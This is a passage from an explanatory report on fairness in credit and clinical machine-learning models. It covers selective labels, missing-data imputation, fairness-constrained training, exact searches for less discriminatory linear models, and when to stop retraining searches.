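More data also can't change the base rates in the population. In the earlier example where 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, a perfect model has an AIR of 0.67. Better data move the bank's model towards that result. If its current model is poor and approves men and women at similar rates, improving it may widen the gap in selection rates while the gap in errors shrinks. Chen and colleagues measure only gaps in error, so their results don't show that collecting data would help a lender whose problem is a low AIR.

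More data also won't correct a biased label, and the label can send the collection effort to the wrong group. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, simulated this with the census income data. They treated recorded income as a biased measure of what people deserved to earn, and created a "true" label that was positive equally often for men and women. They then used an algorithm to choose up to 200 people to label, partly to reduce the gap in true positive rates. The model was more accurate for women when measured against the recorded labels, and this gap in accuracy shrank as labels were added. But it was less accurate for women when measured against the "true" labels, and that gap grew. An algorithm that used the recorded labels to identify the disadvantaged group would have picked men.

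### Data from other hospitals

A hospital that has used all its own records can only get more from elsewhere. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe the resulting trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. A larger training set reduces error, but patients from elsewhere may differ in ways that increase it. They also note that collaborations between medical institutions take years of planning.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, measured how adding data affected different groups at 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 intensive-care patients, then added 1,000 from another hospital. On average, the best choice of added data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Some of this range must be due to chance, because each test used only 400 patients, few of them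 Black at some hospitals, and picking the best and worst results exaggerates random differences.

The same caution applies to the most striking case of harm. At a Boston hospital, adding data from emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients and raised it by 1.6 points for white patients. But the data contained only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions, so a drop of 4.2 points amounts to less than one patient.

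Whether a new source improved accuracy for the target group depended on whether the model then predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in that group. If a model predicts death for 5% of a group and 15% die, at least 10% of its predictions are wrong. The more obvious criteria (the share and number of patients from the target group, and the similarity of the two hospitals' patients) did not predict whether accuracy would improve. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend adding the source that brings the predicted rate closest to the real one. This requires training a trial model for each source, so the hospital must obtain at least a sample of the data before it knows whether they are worth having.

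Adding records from the hospital where a model will be tested doesn't always help the worst-served group either. In *When More is Less* (2023), it lowered performance for that group in 43% of cases. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations. For instance, if one hospital's patients are sicker, a model can learn to recognise that hospital's scans instead of the disease.

### Outcomes that a lender never sees

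A bank faces a further difficulty because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the bank makes more loans under the same rule, it gains repayment records only for the kinds of people it already approves.

The missing outcomes also make some fairness measures impossible to calculate. Suppose 1,000 women apply, the bank approves 400, and 360 of those repay. If none of the 600 refused women would have repaid, the bank's true positive rate for women is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 360 / 960, or 37.5%. The bank's records are consistent with both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the point to the Pareto frontier. An assumption about the refused applicants changes the measured errors of the bank's model and of every alternative, so the models should be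 compared under the same assumption.

One response is to estimate the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions don't guarantee fairness, and proposes a method that predicts the missing outcomes while accounting for prediction errors. In partly simulated tests, the method did about as well as a system given every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) instead prepares for the worst case, and tests this approach in a lending simulation where the model's decisions also change people's credit scores.

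A more direct remedy is deliberate exploration, in which the lender approves a few people the model would refuse to see what happens. The IRS's random audits serve the same purpose. Suppose the bank lends to a random 5% of the 600 women it refused, and 21 of these 30 repay. The bank can then estimate that about 420 of the 600 would have repaid and that its true positive rate is about 46%. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it narrows the plausible range from 37.5–100% to about 41–53%.

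Exploration can be expensive. If a bad loan again costs six times what a good one earns, the nine defaults cost as much as 54 good loans earn, and the net loss equals the profit on 33 good loans. That is more than a quarter of what the bank makes on the 400 women it already approves. The bank would lose less by exploring only among applicants just below its 86% threshold. A loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying loses 0.4 of a good loan's profit on average, so 30 such loans would cost the profit on 12 good ones. But the bank would learn nothing about applicants with lower chances of repaying.

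A lender that made exploratory loans only to women would be using sex to decide who gets credit, which is disparate treatment. It can avoid this by choosing borrowers at random from everyone the model refuses. A group that the model refuses more often will still receive a disproportionately large share of the exploratory loans.

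## Preparing the data: missing values, cleaning and encoding

Before training a model, developers have to handle missing values, correct apparent errors and turn words into numbers. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured how much single preparation steps change a model's fairness. They studied 37 existing pipelines with a total of 69 preparation steps. Most of the pipelines came from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code, and they predict outcomes such as credit risk, high income or survival on the Titanic.

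To test a step, they build the pipeline twice, once with the step and once without it. Both versions learn from the same 70% of the records and make predictions for the other 30%. For each group, the researchers count the people whom the step moves from refusal to approval, subtract those it moves the other way, and divide by the size of the group. The effect on the gap in selection rates is then

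effect = (net approvals gained by the disadvantaged group / its size) − (net approvals gained by the other group / its size).

Suppose a step causes 20 of 1,000 women to gain loans and 30 to lose them, while 40 of 1,000 men gain loans and ten lose them. The approval rate falls by one percentage point for women and rises by three for men, so the effect is four points against women. Biswas and Rajan calculate similar measures for error rates and average all the results over ten runs.

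They call a step biased if it moves the gap in either direction, so a "biased" step can cancel out a disparity that comes from elsewhere. One credit pipeline approves men and women at almost the same rate, but without its two preparation steps, the rate for women is 11.7 points lower than for men. The step responsible is feature selection, which the Monitor varied at Upstart.

Resampling, which here means balancing outcomes rather than demographic groups, had the largest effects. If only a tenth of past borrowers defaulted, a developer might delete some of the repaid loans, or generate artificial defaults, so that the model learns from enough of both. Biswas and Rajan added resampling to models with no other data preparation and found that it increased bias on three of four data sets, though some of that bias favoured the disadvantaged group. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness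 of Software Systems* (2019) also warns that randomly deleting records to balance outcomes may have undesired effects on fairness. Rescaling numbers, for example so that age and income cover the same range, usually made little difference.

Encoding turns categories into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Label encoding uses a single column and numbers the categories, say 0 for tenants, 1 for owners and 2 for people living with their parents. This imposes an order that doesn't exist, and a model may treat a higher number as more of something. On the credit and Titanic data, label encoding made the predictions less fair than one-hot encoding did. One Titanic pipeline encoded the passenger's surname, which had 667 different values among 891 people. Another extracted titles such as Mr and Mrs from the names. This improved its predictions but also produced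 a large disparity between men and women, as one would expect because the titles reveal sex.

Biswas and Rajan also compared performance with and without 63 of the steps, using accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Nineteen steps changed both measures by half a percentage point or less, and nearly all of these barely affected fairness. Seventeen steps improved at least one measure by more than half a point and had moderate to large effects on fairness. Some steps, such as deleting records to balance outcomes in one credit pipeline, made performance worse and also changed fairness. A developer who finds such a step can remove it.

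### Deleting incomplete records

Biswas and Rajan point out that three popular toolkits for measuring fairness automatically delete any record with a missing value. On the Titanic data, where a fifth of the records had a missing value, pipelines that deleted those records were less fair than pipelines that filled in the missing values.

Suppose a bank has records of 8,000 loans to men and 2,000 to women. The income field is blank in 10% of the men's records and 30% of the women's. Deleting the incomplete records removes 800 of the men's and 600 of the women's, so women's share of the data falls from 20% to about 16%.

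With fewer records, the model becomes less accurate, mainly for women. If both groups follow the learning curve of the two hypothetical banks described earlier (α of 2 and β of 0.5), the error rate rises by about 0.9 percentage points for women and 0.1 for men.

Which women's records the bank deletes can matter more. Suppose the blanks are unrelated to repayment among men, so 80% of the remaining men repaid. The table shows three possibilities for the women.

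| Deleted women who had repaid | Remaining women who repaid | Repayment rate among remaining women |
|---|---|---|
| 480 of 600 (80%) | 1,120 of 1,400 | 80% |
| 540 of 600 (90%) | 1,060 of 1,400 | 76% |
| 360 of 600 (60%) | 1,240 of 1,400 | 89% |

In the second case, the data now falsely show women repaying less often than men, and a model can learn this through any features that correlate with sex. In the third case, the error favours women. The bank can find out which case applies before deleting any records, because the incomplete ones still show who repaid.

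Deleting incomplete records also doesn't help at deployment. If a new applicant leaves the income field blank, the bank can't drop her application, so it has to fill in a value.

### Filling in missing laboratory tests

Imputation means filling in missing values. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, studied its effects using data from 36,296 adults in intensive care. Their model used up to 67 laboratory tests from a patient's first day to predict whether the patient would die within the following week. Doctors never order every test, so every imputation method has many missing values to fill in.

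Two simple methods fill in a missing value with an average, either over all patients or over the patient's own group. A more elaborate method, MICE, estimates each missing value from the patient's other values. It does this ten times with some randomness and averages the resulting predictions.

The researchers imagined a hospital that gives priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. They then calculated how many of the patients who died would not have received priority care.

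| How blanks are filled | Overall AUC | Black patients missed | Other patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients | 0.745 | 27.1% | 36.6% |
| Average of Black or of other patients | 0.744 | 45.8% | 35.0% |
| MICE | 0.736 | 31.4% | 37.1% |
| MICE, also using ethnicity | 0.738 | 33.6% | 37.1% |

The first two methods have nearly the same overall AUC, but the gap between Black and other patients reverses. Comparing AUC separately for each group would not have revealed this either, because the AUC for Black patients was 0.807 with the first method and 0.802 with the second. AUC within a group depends only on how its members rank against each other, while access to priority care depends on how they rank against all patients. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the figures for Black patients have standard errors of seven to eight points.

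The pattern was similar for insurance. Switching from the overall average to group averages raised the share of patients missed from 43.7% to 59.6% among the privately insured and lowered it from 33.6% to 31.0% among the publicly insured.

Filling in missing values with a group's own average, as many analysts recommend, can be less accurate than using the overall average if the recorded values are unrepresentative of the group. Suppose doctors weigh members of one group only if they look underweight. The group's recorded weights average 55 kg, its unweighed patients average 80 kg, and all recorded weights in the hospital average 72 kg. The group's average then underestimates the missing weights by 25 kg on average, and the overall average by only 8 kg. If doctors had chosen at random whom to weigh, the group's average would have been better. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the better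 choice depends on why values are missing, which analysts can't determine from the recorded data alone.

Their simulations show that a model's performance on the whole population can hide how filling in missing values affects a minority. They generated a population of 101,000 people, 1,000 of them in the minority, and removed some values. When values were missing because the minority had poorer access to care, filling the gaps with the overall average gave the model an AUC of 0.68 for the minority, while using group averages gave 0.87. When values were missing because guidelines were written for the majority, the overall average did slightly better for the minority (0.79 against 0.75). The AUC for the whole population was at least 0.993 in all four cases.

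Filling in missing values with group averages also carries a legal risk for lenders. If a lender replaces a woman's missing income with the average for women, her score depends on her sex, which risks disparate treatment. Using the overall average avoids this, and so does MICE if it doesn't use the protected attribute.

The largest improvement in the hospital data came from adding a yes-or-no column for each test to record whether its result was missing. With MICE, this raised overall AUC from 0.736 to 0.785. It cut the share of patients missed from 31.4% to 22.9% among Black patients and from 37.1% to 29.4% among others, though the gap between the groups widened slightly. The columns help because a doctor's decision to order a test is informative. But in one of the simulations, adding them to the version of MICE that uses group membership lowered the minority's AUC from 0.80 to 0.69.

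### How often automated cleaning helps

Companies that retrain their models frequently tend to automate data cleaning. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects fairness, using 26,400 models trained on five public data sets. For the four data sets with missing values, it compares models trained on filled-in data with models trained only on the complete records.

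They tested 108 combinations of data set, protected attribute, model type and method for filling in missing values, training 100 models for each. The table shows the number of combinations in which filling in missing values produced a statistically significant change. Precision here means the share of approved people who deserve approval.

| Measure | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
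| Accuracy | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 16 | 52 | 40 |
| Gap in precision | 33 | 51 | 24 |

Filling in missing values rarely made the models less accurate than deletion did, but it widened the gap in true positive rates more than twice as often as it narrowed it. This is evidence against the advice from the Titanic pipelines that deletion is the unfair option. Only 12 of the 108 combinations both raised accuracy and narrowed the gap in true positive rates, and 21 both raised accuracy and narrowed the gap in precision.

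The counts give the direction of each change but not its size, and the 108 combinations are far from independent experiments because they share four data sets. The results also depend on which groups are compared. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women and white men, filling in missing values tended to improve fairness.

The study also tested replacing extreme values with a typical one, and reversing labels that software guessed were wrong. Replacing extreme values mostly lowered accuracy and left fairness unchanged, and where fairness did change, it more often got worse. Reversing labels improved accuracy in most cases and tended to narrow the gap in true positive rates but widen the gap in precision. Banks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about reversing labels, depending on whether they care about missing good borrowers or approving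 bad ones.

No one has a corrected version of these data sets, so an "error" is only an entry that a program flags as suspicious. A flagged entry, such as an unusually high income, may be correct. Only blanks can be identified with certainty, and they were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. Suspected label errors were usually more common in the advantaged group.

### Whether a developer can predict the effect

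In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) removed values from seven complete data sets, so that the correct values were known. They ran 29,736 pipelines with 15 ways of handling the missing values, and compared the results with those of models trained on the complete data.

When the training and test data had the same pattern of missing values, most methods of handling them roughly preserved the gap in true positive rates between groups found in the model trained on complete data. That gap was about one percentage point on heart-disease data and 20 points on bank-marketing data. The main exception was BoostClean, which cleans the data and trains the model together. It halved the bank-marketing gap and almost eliminated a ten-point gap on income data, but its F1 score on the income data was 0.08 lower than that of the other methods. It slightly widened the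 gap on two other data sets.

Arif Khan and colleagues advise against deleting records with missing values, which lowered F1 by as much as 0.1 on a small diabetes data set. But deletion made the bank-marketing model fairer. In their simulation, people in the disadvantaged group were more likely to withhold information that would count against them, and deletion removed those records.

Fairness varied unpredictably when the pattern of missing values differed between training and test data. When values were missing at random from the training data, one of the most accurate methods of filling them in preserved the original gap on the diabetes data if 30% of both sets had missing values, but widened it if the share in the training set was 10% or 50%. When missing values in the training data depended on sex and age, the reverse happened. Part of this may be chance, because the diabetes data have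 fewer than 1,000 records, but a developer with a small data set faces the same noise.

Checking how accurately a method guesses the missing values does not help either. On the diabetes data, a method that got almost every missing category wrong led to models that performed about as well as those from a method that got almost every one right. Methods that guessed equally well for both groups could still lead to unfair models. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Missing Data Imputation in Group Fairness Metrics*, tested six methods of filling in missing values on 13 data sets, with up to 60% of values missing. They likewise found that fairness depended decisively on the method, the type of model and why the values were missing.

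The evidence shows that deletion will probably reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and that rescaling will probably not matter much. It doesn't show which way of filling in missing values will narrow a particular gap, so the developer has to try several. The simple ones are quick to try. On Arif Khan and colleagues' largest data set, with about 242,000 training records, filling in the median or most common value took less than a second, while the slowest method took 29 hours and was not reliably fairer.

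The final check on held-out data should use data with the kind of missing values expected in practice. If the bank is about to make the income field compulsory, a method that worked well on the old, incomplete applications may not work well on the new ones. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that in this situation a developer should treat the spread of results across methods as a measure of how uncertain the model's fairness is, rather than just picking the method with the smallest gap.

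## Credit models tested by FinRegLab: dropping features against changing the training objective

Once the data are ready, the developer decides what the program should minimise in training, usually prediction error alone. A lender that then finds a disparity has traditionally looked for the features behind it, removed or altered them, and retrained the model. It can instead have the program minimise both prediction error and the disparity.

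In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tried both dropping features and changing the training objective on the same credit records. FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests new technology in finance, ran the study jointly with researchers at Stanford's business school.

### The credit records and the models

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Half the records were used for training and half for testing. The 652 features included late payments, balances and length of credit history, but not income or location. The models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on any credit card or go bankrupt within two years. About 15% of applicants with a known outcome did. About 45% of the training records had no outcome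 because lenders had refused the applicant, so this dataset had the selective labels problem too.

The FinRegLab researchers inferred race from names and addresses, and compared white applicants with a single minority group of Black and Hispanic applicants. They built four baseline models.

| Baseline model | Features | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 |
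| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 |

The two larger models are more accurate than the two small ones and have smaller disparities. The researchers caution that the simple models lenders use in practice have been through decades of fairness reviews and may compare better with the larger ones.

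AIR also depends on the cutoff. Here each model's cutoff was set to give a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants, which made it more lenient for the larger neural network than for XGBoost. On a measure that doesn't involve a cutoff, the two models had almost the same disparity.

Seven companies that sell software for analysing models took part in the study. Five of them proposed fairer alternatives to the baselines, and the researchers added their own. Two of the six methods dropped the features most responsible for the disparity. One reweighted the training records so that minority applicants who defaulted counted for less. The other three were automated searches, two of which changed the training objective.

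The researchers plotted each model as a point, with AUC on the vertical axis and AIR on the horizontal. The best models are towards the top right. When a search produces several models, their points form a line that starts at the baseline and slopes down to the right as accuracy falls and AIR rises.

### Three ways to train against a disparity

The researchers' own method used a penalty, so the program minimises loss + λ × disparity. The disparity here is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. Average scores change with every adjustment to the model, which gives the program a direction to move in. AIR would be awkward to use here because it changes only when somebody crosses the cutoff, and most small adjustments leave it the same.

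The weight λ sets how much the loss can increase to reduce the disparity. Suppose a bank could train only five models and measures disparity as the gap in approval rates, written as a fraction (0.20 for 20 percentage points).

| Model | Loss | Gap | Extra loss per point of gap closed | Chosen when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.20 | – | 0 |
| B | 0.302 | 0.15 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.308 | 0.10 | 0.0012 | 0.2 |
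| D | 0.320 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.345 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.6 |

With λ at 0.1, the program will add up to 0.001 of loss to close the gap by one percentage point. It therefore moves from A to B, which adds 0.0004 per point, but not on to C, which adds 0.0012. With λ at 0.2, it goes as far as C. Closing the first five points of the gap adds 0.002 of loss, while closing the last five adds 0.025. Such curves usually steepen in this way.

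A developer who uses a penalty can't tell in advance what gap a given λ will produce. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on the gap, and the program searches for the model with the lowest loss among those below it. A limit of 0.10 selects Model C. One company in the study used a version of this on its own model, maximising AUC while requiring AIR to reach a target.

The two formulations can also select different models. If Model C's loss were 0.315, no value of λ would select it, because B or D would always have a lower total. A limit of 0.10 would still select C.

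The reductions method, a well-known way to train under a constraint, replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary ones. The developer trains a model and checks its disparity. If the gap is over the limit, the method changes the weights or labels of the training records to increase the reward for approving the disadvantaged group, and trains again. After many rounds, it returns a mixture of the trained models and picks one at random for each applicant. An equal mixture of models B and D, for example, has an average gap of 0.10 and an average loss of 0.311, which beats the less accurate version of C.

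A lender can hardly use such a mixture, though, because a refused applicant could keep reapplying until a random draw resulted in approval, as Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*.

Adversarial debiasing, which Upstart favoured, measures the disparity with a second model, the adversary. The adversary sees only the first model's scores and learns to predict each applicant's group from them. The developer then adjusts the first model to minimise

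its own loss − λ × the adversary's loss,

which rewards it for predicting repayment well and for giving the adversary little to go on. The adversary trains again on the new scores, and the two steps alternate.

Suppose half the applicants are men, and 70% of men but 50% of women score above 0.8. An adversary that predicts "man" above 0.8 and "woman" below it is right 60% of the time. If the first model changes so that 60% of each group score above 0.8, the same rule is right half the time. When no adversary can beat chance, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and any cutoff gives equal approval rates. To aim for equalized odds instead, the developer also gives the adversary each applicant's actual outcome. Men and women who repay must then have the same distribution of scores, and so must men and women who default. The developer discards the adversary after training.

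### What the searches found

On the XGBoost baseline, the automated searches could raise AIR by about ten percentage points while lowering AUC by about 2.5 points. Of the two feature-dropping proposals, one reduced the disparity but lost a lot of accuracy, and the other lost accuracy without reducing the disparity. Reweighting changed almost nothing, perhaps because the company supplied only four different weights.

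The loss of 2.5 points is about half of XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression. Some lenders wouldn't accept it. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, describes companies that choose the fairest of thousands of candidate models within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. If that tolerance applies to AUC, the 2.9% fall from 0.871 to 0.846 is too large, and the lender would have to choose a more accurate but less fair model on the curve. But a lender still using FinRegLab's logistic regression could have improved both AUC and AIR by switching to one of the fairer XGBoost models, which had an AUC of 0.85 and an AIR of around 0.8.

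The next table shows the fairest model from each automated search, for a lender that approves everyone with a predicted default risk below 20%. The AIRs are calculated from the rounded approval rates.

| Model | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost baselines | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| First search | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Second search | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
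| Third search | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Part of the third search's gain comes from approving more people. If a fifth of applicants belong to the minority group, as in the test data, its model approves about 84% of all applicants, compared with 74% for the baseline. Lenient cutoffs raise AIR even without retraining. The baseline models reach an AIR of 0.8 if the lender accepts predicted risks of up to 30–40%. A bank with a fixed amount to lend would have to tighten the third model's cutoff and lose some of the improvement. The second search is more convincing because it leaves white approvals unchanged.

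All three models also approved more minority applicants who went on to default. (The published figures for wrongful refusals can't all be right. They include a fall of 24 percentage points from a starting rate of 10%.)

Results for the other models were mostly similar. Dropping features from the logistic regression sometimes improved accuracy, and in some cases fairness too. Fairness improved partly because the researchers let a selection program replace the dropped features with others from the full set. On the companies' own models, two searches that used adversarial debiasing did well, while three that dropped features did not consistently do well. One of those three raised AIR a lot with little loss of AUC, but did not similarly narrow the gap between average scores.

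No automated method was best in every case. Blattner and colleagues suspect that each did best on the fairness measure it was built to optimise, so a lender that cares about fairness in approvals should measure that directly, even if it trains its model on a fairness measure based on average scores.

### Why dropping features failed

The researchers reweighted applicants so that a feature the software had identified as a source of the disparity had the same distribution in both groups. With the better kinds of software, this changed AIR by 0.17 on average, and in about nine cases out of ten it had more effect than reweighting on a randomly chosen feature, so the companies had not simply picked the wrong features.

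Reweighting applicants, however, differs from dropping a feature. If the researchers give more weight to minority applicants with low card balances, they also give more weight to those applicants' other characteristics, such as fewer late payments. Deleting the balance column leaves the late-payment data unchanged, along with dozens of other columns that carry much of the same information. The retrained model can use them to reproduce most of the disparity, but it has lost some detail that helped it predict default.

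One of the three automated searches left the training objective unchanged and did about as well as the two that changed it. It tried many combinations of features and hyperparameters without using race, so that a separate compliance team could compare the resulting models for accuracy and disparity. The Monitor did something similar at Upstart. The study is therefore evidence against removing a few suspicious features by hand, but it gives little reason to prefer a new training objective to a thorough automated search that keeps the old one.

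### Other applicants and other data

To see whether the improvements would last, Blattner and colleagues built a second data set with more applicants from areas where many Black and Hispanic people live. The minority share rose from about 20% to 28%. Default rates rose too, from 22% to 34% in the minority group and from 13% to 19% among white applicants.

The models became less accurate on these applicants and mostly had larger disparities, although the gap in average scores shrank for some of the simple models. The fairer alternatives kept their advantage over the baselines without retraining. When the companies searched again using the new data, the automated methods raised AIR by a similar amount and lowered AUC by about three points. The new models were hardly better than the old alternatives, differing by less than one point of AUC and less than five points of AIR.

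The companies also ran a search on the new data without being given anyone's race, so they had to predict it. The same improvement in fairness then lowered AUC by one or two points more than it did with recorded race. That is a small loss for a lender without reliable data on race, but using predicted race in training raises the same legal doubts as using recorded race.

Two years later, FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) tested a change in the data by combining credit-bureau records with bank-account data on people's income and spending, known as cash flow data. It checked the models' predictions against accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The machine-learning model that used both sources was the most predictive overall and for every subgroup. It also had the highest approval rates for most subgroups at most levels of risk, and it approved relatively few people who then defaulted.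 The machine-learning model that used only bureau data generally came second.

Chen and colleagues would predict this pattern if the bureau files left out information that distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. But higher approval rates for most groups don't necessarily narrow the gap between them, since white applicants' approvals may rise as much as everyone else's.

### Proving that no fairer linear model exists

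If any of these searches finds nothing, a plaintiff can argue that the lender didn't look hard enough. Training methods also usually minimise smooth stand-ins for the quantities that matter, such as average scores in place of approvals, so the model that does best on the stand-in may not do best on the real measure.

Gillis and colleagues remove both doubts for one class of models, linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of her features is high enough. Their program solves this problem:

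minimise the largest gap between groups in the share of repayers refused,

subject to: share of repayers refused ≤ baseline's share + slack,

and: share of defaulters approved ≤ baseline's share + slack.

They limit the two kinds of error separately because a lender's profit depends on both. A single limit on overall accuracy would allow a model that refuses fewer good borrowers but approves more bad ones, which could be ruinous. The slack is zero if the alternative must do at least as well as the baseline.

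The program gives each applicant a variable that equals 1 if the model gets that applicant wrong and 0 if it doesn't, so it counts actual mistakes. With 1,000 applicants there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of mistakes, far too many to check individually. The solver instead divides the possibilities into branches and calculates the smallest disparity that any model in a branch could have. If that is no smaller than the disparity of the best model found so far, it discards the whole branch. Once no remaining branch could contain a better model, the best one found is provably the least discriminatory linear model for those applicants and features.

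If the solver runs out of time, it still reports a lower bound on the gap. Suppose the best model found has a gap of three points and the bound is two. Further searching could then reduce the gap by at most one point.

The researchers ran 18 audits, using three public data sets, two types of baseline model and three scenarios: normal use, a stricter cutoff, and a population in which fewer people repay. The data were home-equity credit records from the scoring company FICO, German credit records, and census income data, where predicting a high income stands in for approval. The audits compared men and women, except in the FICO data, where they compared people with short and long credit files. The researchers trained the baselines on 60% of the records, searched for an alternative on another 20%, and kept the last 20% for a final check.

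In all 18 audits, the program found a model with a smaller gap on the records it searched, and in 14 it proved within an hour that the model was optimal. In 15, the gap was also smaller on the held-out records.

The alternative met the accuracy conditions much less often on the held-out records, keeping both error rates at or below the baseline's in only two of the 18 audits. The table gives the held-out results for logistic regression baselines in normal use, with the baseline's figure first.

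| Data | Gap between groups in repayers refused | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10.2, 2.3 points | 51.2%, 52.1% | 11.6%, 12.6% |
| German credit | 6.9, 4.7 points | 42.4%, 20.9% | 34.4%, 62.3% |
| Census income (high earners in place of repayers) | 4.7, 4.3 points | 84.1%, 82.8% | 1.2%, 1.1% |

The FICO result is still good, since the alternative closes most of the gap while raising each error rate by about one point. In the German data, the alternative approves nearly twice as many defaulters. That search used only about 200 applicants and 56 features, and it found a model that refused no repayers among those 200, a result that did not hold beyond that sample. A proof of optimality applies only to the sample searched, and an exact search fits the chance patterns in a small sample more closely than an ordinary search does.

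A proof can still settle part of a dispute. If the solver finds a better model, a plaintiff can present it to the court and test its performance on held-out data. If the solver proves that no better model exists, the lender can show that its disparity doesn't come from failing to search linear models thoroughly. The Monitor couldn't have shown this at Upstart because it couldn't try every subset of features. The auditor needs only data on the applicants and the baseline's two error rates, not the lender's model, which is often a trade secret.

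Gillis and colleagues caution that even with such a proof, a non-linear model, a new feature or a different prediction target might still reduce the disparity. They also warn that a dishonest lender could choose whichever measure of disparity makes its model look best. They treat the model that the search returns as evidence that a lender should go back and develop a better one, rather than as a model it should simply adopt.

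### Side effects

Training against a disparity can be unstable. In the five-model example with the less accurate version of C, raising λ from 0.17 to 0.19 switches the program from B to D, which cuts the gap from 15 points to five. Adversarial debiasing is even harder to tune, because each model keeps changing in response to the other and training may never converge. An arbitrary technical setting can therefore decide which applicants get loans, even if the approval rates for each group look much the same.

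A group that isn't in the objective can also end up worse off. Blattner and colleagues used a single minority group partly to avoid deciding what to do when a change helps one group and hurts another. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 Hispanic applicants. A new model that approves 45 Black and 75 Hispanic applicants raises approvals for the combined group from 110 to 120 but leaves Black applicants worse off. The developer can put each group into the objective separately, as the exact search allows, but each added requirement leaves fewer models to choose from.

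Even the group that the objective is meant to help may get worse decisions. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, imagine a lender whose records on one group are mostly blank, and which equalises approval rates by tossing a weighted coin for those applicants. Whether a good borrower in that group is approved then depends on luck. The loss term in a penalised objective discourages this only weakly when the group is small. Caro and Nelson would limit gaps in accuracy as well as in approvals, and would set the allowed gaps according to the model's overall performance.

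The last difficulty is explaining credit decisions. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, and regulators have long looked for an understandable link between each feature and creditworthiness. A penalty can shrink the weight on late payments partly because late payments are more common in one group, and the lender then can't justify that weight by credit risk alone. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title as the main study, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) see an advantage in automated procedures, which people can often describe more completely than the judgement of a developer who picks features by hand. A regulator could inspect the loss, the disparity measure and λ, which would help with supervision, but a refused applicant would still need to know which entries in her credit file counted against her.

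## Retraining the same model and keeping the least discriminatory version

A lender can also look for a fairer model without changing its data, features or training objective. It trains the same kind of model many times, discards the versions that aren't accurate enough for its business, and keeps the one with the smallest disparity. The search relies on model multiplicity and uses race or sex only to compare finished models, as the Monitor did at Upstart.

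A lender could keep retraining indefinitely, because the next version might always be less discriminatory. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding when the lender has searched enough.

### Why the versions differ

Training a model involves random choices, which the program takes from a sequence that depends on a starting number called the seed. In a random forest, the seed determines which records and features each tree uses. In a neural network, it determines the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the records. A developer can also change which records go into the training set.

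Most applicants get the same decision from every version. The decisions that change are mostly for applicants close to the cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 100 in each group are borderline. One version approves 60 of the borderline men and 40 of the borderline women, and another approves 45 and 55. Both approve 100 borderline applicants, and if these applicants are about equally likely to repay, both versions are about equally accurate. But the men's approval rate minus the women's is three percentage points higher under the first version.

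### When to stop

The lender first fixes its training procedure and the lowest accuracy it will accept. After training each acceptable model, it follows four steps:

1. Note the smallest disparity found so far.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one.
3. Multiply this limit by the largest possible gain. A gap can't shrink below zero, so the largest possible gain is the whole of the smallest gap found so far.
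4. Stop if the result is below the cost of training one model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit.

The second step is the difficult one, because the lender doesn't know what share of the possible models would beat its best one. If the share were 3%, the chance that 100 models in a row all missed it would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A lender that had decided in advance to train exactly 100 models could therefore be about 95% confident that the share is no more than 3%. But a lender that checks after every model has many opportunities to stop at a misleading moment. Hays and colleagues use a higher limit that holds at every step at once:

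limit = 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

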